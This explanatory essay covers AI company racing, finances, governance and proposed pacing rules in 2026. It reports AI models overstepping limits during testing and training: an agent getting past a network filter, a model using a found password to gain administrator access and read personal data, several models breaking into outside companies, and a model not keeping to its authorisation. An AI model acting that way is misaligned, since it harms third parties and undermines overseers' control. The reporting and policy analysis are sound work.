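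The models generally assume that rivals agree about the danger, but AI companies may not. Suppose one firm thinks the risks are 10% and 20%, while the other thinks they are 50% and 70%. The optimist goes fast whatever its rival does. The pessimist knows this and expects a payoff of 10 from being careful and 15 from going fast, so it goes fast too, even though it thinks this makes catastrophe more likely than not. One confident firm can be enough to draw frightened rivals into a race.

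They also treat each company as a single decision-maker that maximises profit. Founders may care about the public or about being first for its own sake, investors can replace them, and employees can resign in protest. These factors could make a company either more or less cautious.

Most of the company models leave out governments, which could punish a firm for breaking an agreement or push it to go faster. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) instead models the race between the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to those two countries, but states have military reasons to want a lead, which a firm's profits don't account for.

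The models also rely on the simplifying assumption that safety work takes time or computing power away from progress. Some of it does, such as a long test before release. But training an AI system to follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, so a company has good reason to do it quickly. The models may therefore exaggerate how much some precautions slow progress, though probably not for precautions that prevent rare disasters and that customers would not notice.

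The assumption that matters most is the prize for coming first. When Gan removes it, three labs that still count only a third of the hazard they add take 55 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe is 12%. So far there is little sign of a lasting prize in the market, since the lead passes from one company to another within weeks and no company dominates. But a company that expects an intelligence explosion has reason to think AGI will be different, because a lead of a few months could become permanent once AI starts improving itself. That expectation could make companies race even if it is wrong.

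## What have the companies done when caution cost them time or money?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed work on their best AI systems more than once in 2026, with no agreement that others would do the same. In the models of racing, a company that slows down alone mostly helps its rivals. Both companies had also loosened earlier promises about slowing down. How to interpret these decisions depends on how much money was at stake and whether an accident had left the company much choice.

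### How much is at stake

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. HeadTopics' *Anthropic Raises $81 Billion in Record IPO, Closes First Day at $97.17* reports growth of 47% over that quarter, down from 144% in the quarter before. OpenAI publishes less about its finances. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters report that in October OpenAI told investors its revenue was running at $50 billion a year and would reach a rate of $70 billion by the end of 2026.

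Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of that was an accounting charge. The company had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the recorded value of that debt rose as the shares became more valuable. Mowshowitz points out that the business itself brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used.

Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are a more serious burden. HeadTopics puts them at about $900 billion up to 2045, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030 and $70 billion due within a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to a competitor, SpaceXAI, the name xAI has taken under its owner SpaceX. Payments will be about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers are running. Customers mostly pay Anthropic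 for what they use, while many of its computing costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and at greater risk of default.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock-market debut, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). A private sale raised another $26 billion. The shares closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.27 trillion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* says the smooth debut increased the pressure on OpenAI to list soon.

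Anthropic can easily afford a pause of a few weeks. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the two share sales added $107 billion. Together these would cover roughly half of what it owes suppliers by 2030. It could not afford a pause that stopped revenue from growing for several years, unless the suppliers agreed to wait.

### What Anthropic told its investors

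Investors can sue a company that misstates facts in a prospectus, so Anthropic's filing of 26 October is good evidence of what the company has done. It is weaker evidence of how worried the company is, because listing every conceivable risk protects a company against later lawsuits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert on listings who says long lists are common. Still, Anthropic's 93 pages are far more than the 38 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

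Anthropic wrote in an earlier draft of its IPO filing that new models drive its revenue and that it considers a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier, according to Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that in the final version, the company warns that safety measures may hurt its revenue growth and slow its progress against competitors, who may not take similar measures.

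Anthropic also told investors in the draft that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, but that it believes the market will reward reliable and secure systems. Both can be true, since customers notice reliability but not protection against rare disasters. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, but Wang and Soni add that, according to a separate company disclosure, safety work received roughly 6% of Anthropic's research computing during one week in July. That share may understate the effort, since some safety work needs many people and few chips.

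Boston 25 News reports another warning that a serious incident at any frontier company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to want its rivals to be careful, even about incidents far short of catastrophe.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concludes that Anthropic will host outside evaluators but otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. But the same filing disclosed a delay that Anthropic had chosen on its own.

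### Who can put safety before profit?

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business has been one since October 2025. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The law gives directors room to sacrifice profit but does little to make them do it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so a member of the public who fears a reckless release cannot sue under this law.

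Anthropic added a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust elects and removes the directors who hold a majority of board seats. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, and none of its described powers lets it halt a training run. It would have to appoint directors willing to do these things.

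The seven founders control most other matters. They jointly own a company that holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* adds that they decide by majority how to use it. Four founders can therefore outvote all public shareholders combined. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, which he regards as a body more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

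Public investors therefore cannot remove Anthropic's founders for deciding that a pause is necessary. Stuart Russell's explanation that chief executives can't stop because investors would replace them doesn't fit Anthropic, and it fits Meta poorly because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes there. Shareholders can still sell, which makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of staff's shares.

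OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger on paper. An October 2025 restructuring gave a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the business and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow its release. However, accounts of the pauses in 2026 mention OpenAI's managers and researchers but not this committee.

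An earlier attempt to use such powers failed. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. Within five days Altman had returned and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. A legal right to overrule management is hard to use if the staff side with management and can take their knowledge elsewhere.

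These structures also deal only with control of the company. Anthropic still has to pay its computing bills, and customers can still switch to a newer model.

### The promises they loosened

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing training if its models became dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

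This kind of change fits the racing models, in which a firm with a rival close behind loses more by being careful. The exception is also very wide, because hardly any developer could claim a significant lead in November 2026, when three or four points separated the top three AI models. No accident forced Anthropic to drop the pledge, and it lost only some trust by doing so.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog essay, argues that Anthropic's retreat was gradual. It says that the original policy already contained an escape clause, that version 2.0 replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones in October 2024, and that Anthropic's valuation was higher at each step. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the month it released version 3.0. The valuations are weak evidence, though, because they rose so steadily that any policy change, whether stricter or looser, would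 have coincided with a higher one.

OpenAI had made its own promises conditional ten months earlier, in April 2025, when it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its safety requirements. The clause allowed OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm.

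That last condition provides less protection than it seems to. Once one company has released a dangerous system, a second may add little to the danger, and a third even less. Each later developer could then honestly say that its own release made hardly any difference.

The clause on rivals may not last, because OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes plans for stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards but doesn't mention the clause. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

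Independent graders rated these policies poorly. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 after the changes of October 2024, and to 1.7 in October 2025. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta grades in the D range. None got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for a pause, so it isn't neutral, but SaferAI's scores were also low. Both sets of grades predate the pauses of 2026. They also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company can get more credit for a firm written promise than for a pause it hadn't promised.

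### What they stopped, and for how long

| Start (2026) | What the company held back | Duration | Did an incident come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | About four months | None known |
| August | OpenAI: training aimed at deployment | Two weeks | Yes |
| August | Anthropic: some hacking tests and riskier training | Several weeks | Yes |
| September | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | Until it trusted new safeguards | Yes |
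| September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Yes, and the model did badly in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No, according to Anthropic |

OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. The company stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, dates the restart of that run to 28 August. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, as saying that people could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, "as long as it takes to get there".

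OpenAI said the changes were part of a wider tightening and not solely a response to the break-in. It also had evidence that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, which would have been a reason to act even without the break-in. The pause did not delay Astra for long, and OpenAI began releasing it in early September. The new monitoring may be a larger burden. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts its computing overhead at about 20%, which will last as long as OpenAI keeps the monitoring running.

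OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September. It said it would stop all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI has since said that pausing training and evaluation brings a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's statement.

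OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a model it could have sold. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and says that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship.

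The timing was bad for OpenAI. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and a month later Mowshowitz judged it clearly the best model available. A company that cared only about its competitive position would have been tempted to release GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. But self-interest could also explain the decision to hold it back, because a flagship that exceeded its authority in customers' systems would have been a commercial disaster after such a summer. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show whether OpenAI solved the problem or only reduced it.

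### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's delay was the longest. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a highly critical blog post, cites an October message in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. If he is right, it also set the company back more than any other delay, and no known incident forced it. But he gave that estimate months afterwards, and outsiders can't measure a lead over models that rivals had not released. The precaution was also imperfect, since an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

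Anthropic's August pause was more like OpenAI's. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during badly configured tests, the company suspended some hacking tests and riskier training environments. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports details the company first gave in its prospectus. In one case, a model given an impossible task found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read someone's personal data.

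In the prospectus, Anthropic also made the first public mention of the delay to its next model, writing that it had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect the weights from theft. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented the delay as part of a wider effort to slow down. By then the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and the reasons included better alignment as well as security. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the delay.

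Guarding the weights protects the public, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards. It also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so even a company with no interest in safety might have accepted that part of the delay. Commercial self-interest less obviously explains the extra work on alignment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists dozens of technical staff who have moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and says more than 100 others are now following, including several senior leaders.

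Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose the delay pushed Anthropic's whole revenue curve back by six weeks, and revenue would otherwise have kept growing by 47% a quarter. Revenue would then be about 16% lower at any later date during that growth. The real loss is probably much smaller than this rough estimate, because Anthropic still has Fable 5.2 to sell. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) also notes that smaller research projects are continuing, which will recover some of the lost time.

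Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. For the first fourteen days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research into making later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that safety research is exempt and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

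The blog makes the same objection to the main delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day that training starts. That is true, but the blog also concedes that Anthropic probably did postpone something, given the legal risk of a false prospectus. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check such dates. Anthropic promised them the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz reports that they have received less, partly because the company wants to protect its secrets.

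### Did rivals follow?

Amodei believes that good practice spreads through competition, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting them. For example, Anthropic promised to host outside evaluators in September, and OpenAI soon promised the same.

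However, no rival is known to have matched the six-week delay. OpenAI published a statement the day Amodei announced it, calling for shared limits on superintelligence but including no new delay. So far rivals have copied a measure that takes some staff time and makes them give up some secrecy, but not one that would set them back a month or more.

Mowshowitz raises a more basic objection to the race to the top. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Anthropic therefore encourages other companies to race for capability as well as to be careful. That trade is worthwhile only if Anthropic's precautions are good enough, and Mowshowitz thinks they are badly inadequate.

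The remaining American developers mostly carried on. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. It announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access, two days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and released several more models in November, including the small and cheap Hydrogen that Mowshowitz mentions. But ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports Zuckerberg's claim that Meta had delayed a Muse model, as well as his suggestion that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. One of Meta's models had broken into another company during a test the month before.

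In September, Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but xAI has since moved on to Grok 4.7 and a trial of Grok 4.8. Anthropic also pays Musk's SpaceX for computing, so he profits when that rival grows.

Anthropic's example may still have had an effect despite these releases. A model released in November reflects decisions made months earlier, so any change in Google's or xAI's training plans might not be visible until 2027.

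### Are the warnings publicity?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, according to UA.News. Regulatory capture here means that a leading company helps write the rules to burden its competitors. Tech Trenches also criticizes the timing of Anthropic's warnings, listing some that appeared close to a product launch or funding round, and argues that testing and waiting periods burden a newcomer far more than a giant.

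Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. The economist Alex Tabarrok defends the company on different grounds. He argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate about AI is public. That defence weakened in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. The draft was milder than what Amodei publicly asked for six weeks later.

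The pattern of dates proves little. Anthropic launched a model or raised money in most months of 2026, so almost any warning it published would have come close to one or the other. Tech Trenches admits that it cannot prove anyone timed the warnings to coincide with these events.

In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger and tries to sound like a normal company. That counts against the view that the warnings are mainly a sales pitch to investors, since the prospectus would be the obvious place to make that pitch. But it also suggests that Anthropic adjusts its tone to its audience. It presented the training delay as a business risk before the listing and as an example of responsible leadership afterwards.

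Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value. This reaction to the delay looks like support for the publicity charge, but some funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, a firm whose indexes many investment funds copy, was adding them to its global indexes at the close of trading. Parekh gives a price of $98.85 in early trading, so about half of the rise came later in the day. Investors evidently didn't treat six weeks as a serious loss. They may have thought the delay would do little harm, welcomed the precautions or taken the warnings as a sign of how powerful the next model will be. How much of the rise came from any of these reasons, rather than from the forced buying, can't be determined from one day's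 price.

The companies plausibly benefit from their warnings, but their record is evidence against the stronger charge that the warnings are insincere. OpenAI abandoned a model weeks before its launch while a rival had a better one on sale, and Anthropic appears to have kept Mythos from the public for about four months. Neither decision was purely selfless, because a bad release would also have hurt the company, but both would be strange if the executives considered the danger a marketing invention.

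## What would make it safer for a company to slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, somewhat against their own interests, while most of their rivals carried on. A measure could make slowing down less risky by binding rivals too, reducing the reward for coming first, revealing hidden progress, or making firms pay for the harm they cause.

In the first two-firm game, where the risk of catastrophe rose to 20% if both firms rushed, a rule requiring both to be careful would raise each firm's expected payoff from 40 to 49. Reducing the winner's prize also works, but only if the reduction is large. If the winner keeps 70 of the 100 and the loser gets the rest, a firm with a careful rival can still expect 55.8 from rushing and 49 from being careful. Rushing stops being the better choice only when the winner keeps less than about 57.

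### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) calls this the essay's most important concession. Amodei's remedy was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October.

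An evaluator with full access to a company's work could detect hidden progress and tell rivals whether the company had kept to an agreed limit, without revealing trade secrets such as how its models work. Bank supervisors do something similar when they examine a bank's books and keep the details confidential.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that Anthropic did not let METR assess how much computing power went to making models more capable and how much to safety. METR also couldn't publish the company's own estimate of its progress on fundamental algorithms. The first restriction is more damaging for pacing. In Gan's model of the race, a common rule would fix the share of computing that goes to capability research, so a rival who wanted to know whether Anthropic had really slowed down would ask for that share first.

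### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits the other big American developers to outside checks too. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee receives the reports and ensures problems are fixed.

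The signatories also promised to meet and set common standards. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and still comply.

The Accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, it would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. He says the audits could still lower the risk by improving safety work. The Accord may matter more as a first draft of a law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the passage "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

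### Could the companies simply agree to slow down?

OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that the leading laboratories should agree on safety principles and on "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics", as Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. A year later the companies had promised to discuss standards but had not agreed on how fast to develop AI.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if another safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A promise like that would reduce the fear of losing, but OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies, and no rival is known to have made the same promise.

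Competition law is an obstacle to an agreement between companies to slow down. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors agreeing to produce less. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to release better models for six months, they would be agreeing to withhold improvements from customers.

Companies that agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law even if their intentions were good. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger, and advocates of pacing now make a similar argument about AI. Regulators also have reason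 to be suspicious, because a joint slowdown can benefit the companies and harm the public. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government case accusing them of working together to delay equipment that would have reduced pollution.

European law is somewhat more flexible because it can exempt an agreement that benefits consumers and preserves enough competition. No court in either system has ruled on a pause in AI development.

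Competitors can usually share safety research, write technical standards and lobby together for a new law. They can also ask the US Department of Justice beforehand whether it would challenge a particular plan. A law that set the limit itself would remove most of the antitrust risk, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. In his September essay, Amodei asked democratic governments to govern the pace together with the industry.

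### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further than their company's earlier statements. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles for shared standards. The first would limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second would require a developer to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each capability threshold.

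Altman and Brockman justify the limit partly by the risk that a system has the wrong goals, but they also argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. People who couldn't follow its plans would have little choice but to trust it. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to become.

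A limit of this kind could considerably reduce the reward for getting ahead. The first company to reach it would have to stop there, and its rivals could catch up while it waited. OpenAI says it wants a market in which many companies succeed, and a limit would make a single permanent winner less likely. Companies would still compete to reach the limit, though, and the first one there could gain customers while it waited.

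The proposal is weakest on enforcement. It says the standards should apply consistently to everyone, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It also gives governments no particular role. The proposal would do little to reassure a company that suspects its rivals of cheating, and OpenAI already complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing what other laboratories are doing.

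### Perplexity, the proposed yardstick

OpenAI wants to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token the model gives a probability to every possible next one, and it scores well if it gave a high probability to the token that actually comes. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

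log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

and perplexity is e raised to that power.

Suppose a text has two tokens, and a model gives the first a probability of 50% and the second 12.5%. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08) ÷ 2 = 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it chose at random among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gives both tokens 50% has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

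Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The last two columns of the table follow from those scores if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. Microsoft tested its own model on the same text.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the actual token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
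| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 2.27 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki favors this measure because large new abilities have appeared as the score fell, although nobody knew in advance which ability would come at which score. He therefore wants developers to agree on a score that none will go below until they can monitor AI much better. They now rely heavily on reading the intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers, and he wants them to have a new method to replace this one before they go below the agreed score.

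A developer can get around a limit on computing power by finding a more efficient algorithm. A limit based on perplexity would account for that improvement, because the new algorithm would also lower the model's perplexity.

Pachocki concedes that perplexity has four weaknesses, and one of them seems to make it almost useless as a company's only measure. It misses improvements made after pretraining, including the step-by-step reasoning behind much of the recent progress. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. A limit set just past GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress that OpenAI's customers have noticed since. OpenAI does say that developers should use perplexity alongside other tests, and those tests would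 have to detect much of the progress.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each uses its own test text and splits text into tokens differently. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because OpenAI let it use the test text and both companies split text in the same way. Microsoft suggests measuring the score per byte instead, which would solve the token problem, but companies would still need a common text. OpenAI's text is its internal code, so outsiders can't check the results, but publishing it would let developers train on it. An independent body could keep a test text secret and run the test for everyone.

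The score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Perplexity is a particularly odd measure of how far AI exceeds people, because people are bad at predicting the next token. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models of that time did it better than its human volunteers. By this measure, AI passed human level years ago, when it was plainly not superintelligent.

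No model can reach a score of zero, because nobody can predict every word another person will write, but nobody knows what the lowest possible score is. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.6, but 13% if it were 0.3. Companies could therefore agree on a limit of 0.70 without knowing how much of the avoidable error it allowed them to remove.

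### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his proposals a few hours before OpenAI's. He would rather have a law than a pact between companies. One company that refuses to take part could endanger everyone, and he compares AI to aviation and medicines, where safety rules are compulsory. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, set out five principles that would apply to frontier companies:

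1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
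4. A significantly more capable model can't help to improve later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. An agency sets thresholds of capability and blocks models that pass them without matching safety and security.

The fourth principle is the most original. Amodei compares it to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. Today, a company that finishes a model much better at AI research than its last one can immediately use it to develop a successor. Under his proposal, the company would first have to study the model for two or three months, though it could use it for safety work in the meantime.

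A waiting period sets a minimum length for each round of self-improvement, which rules out the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion. Its effect depends on how long the rounds would otherwise be. The table shows the number of rounds in a year, assuming that work on each successor has to wait for the newest model.

| Time to build each successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
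| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The longest wait would halve the number of rounds if each round takes 90 days, and cut it by nine-tenths if each takes ten days. So the rule would do much more to prevent a runaway than to slow development at its present pace. The actual reduction would be smaller in every case, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

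A wait of two or three months would also reduce the reward for being first. The leading American companies are so close together that the leader could lose much of its advantage in that time, before its new model started helping it pull further ahead.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait stops a new model from starting on its successor the day it is ready, but at today's pace the company would lose at most about one round in seven. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. A short wait makes sense for a company acting alone, because its rivals don't have to wait too.

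Much would depend on the wording. A company might release a series of slightly improved models, none "significantly" more capable than the last. It might also call work on reliability a safety project even though the same work makes a model better at research. Only someone inside the company could tell whether this was happening, so the fourth principle can't work without the third.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks the proposed wait is too short. He says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that Amodei's plan would let companies get dangerously close to full self-improvement and wouldn't stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The table supports his view for the first few rounds, though the agency could change that by extending the wait. In the same article, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging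 models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so a regulator's approval might only make dangerous work look respectable. The July attack on Hugging Face somewhat supports their worry, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test meant to measure their abilities.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. But in the essay, Amodei now wants regulators to be able to act before a danger is imminent, and Lotz quotes him saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which leaves states free to go further. To test Anthropic's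 commitment, Bullock proposes writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

Such a bill would have better prospects in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a majority, but Trump could veto it.

### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

Scientific American noted in June that Anthropic was calling for a slowdown in a race in which it was a front-runner. Rules can protect whoever is ahead, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over billions of dollars in revenue and a newcomer can't. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, makes this objection in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thinks the established companies would write the rules and then shut newcomers out. He also asks who would keep the regulators honest once they could shut down an entire industry.

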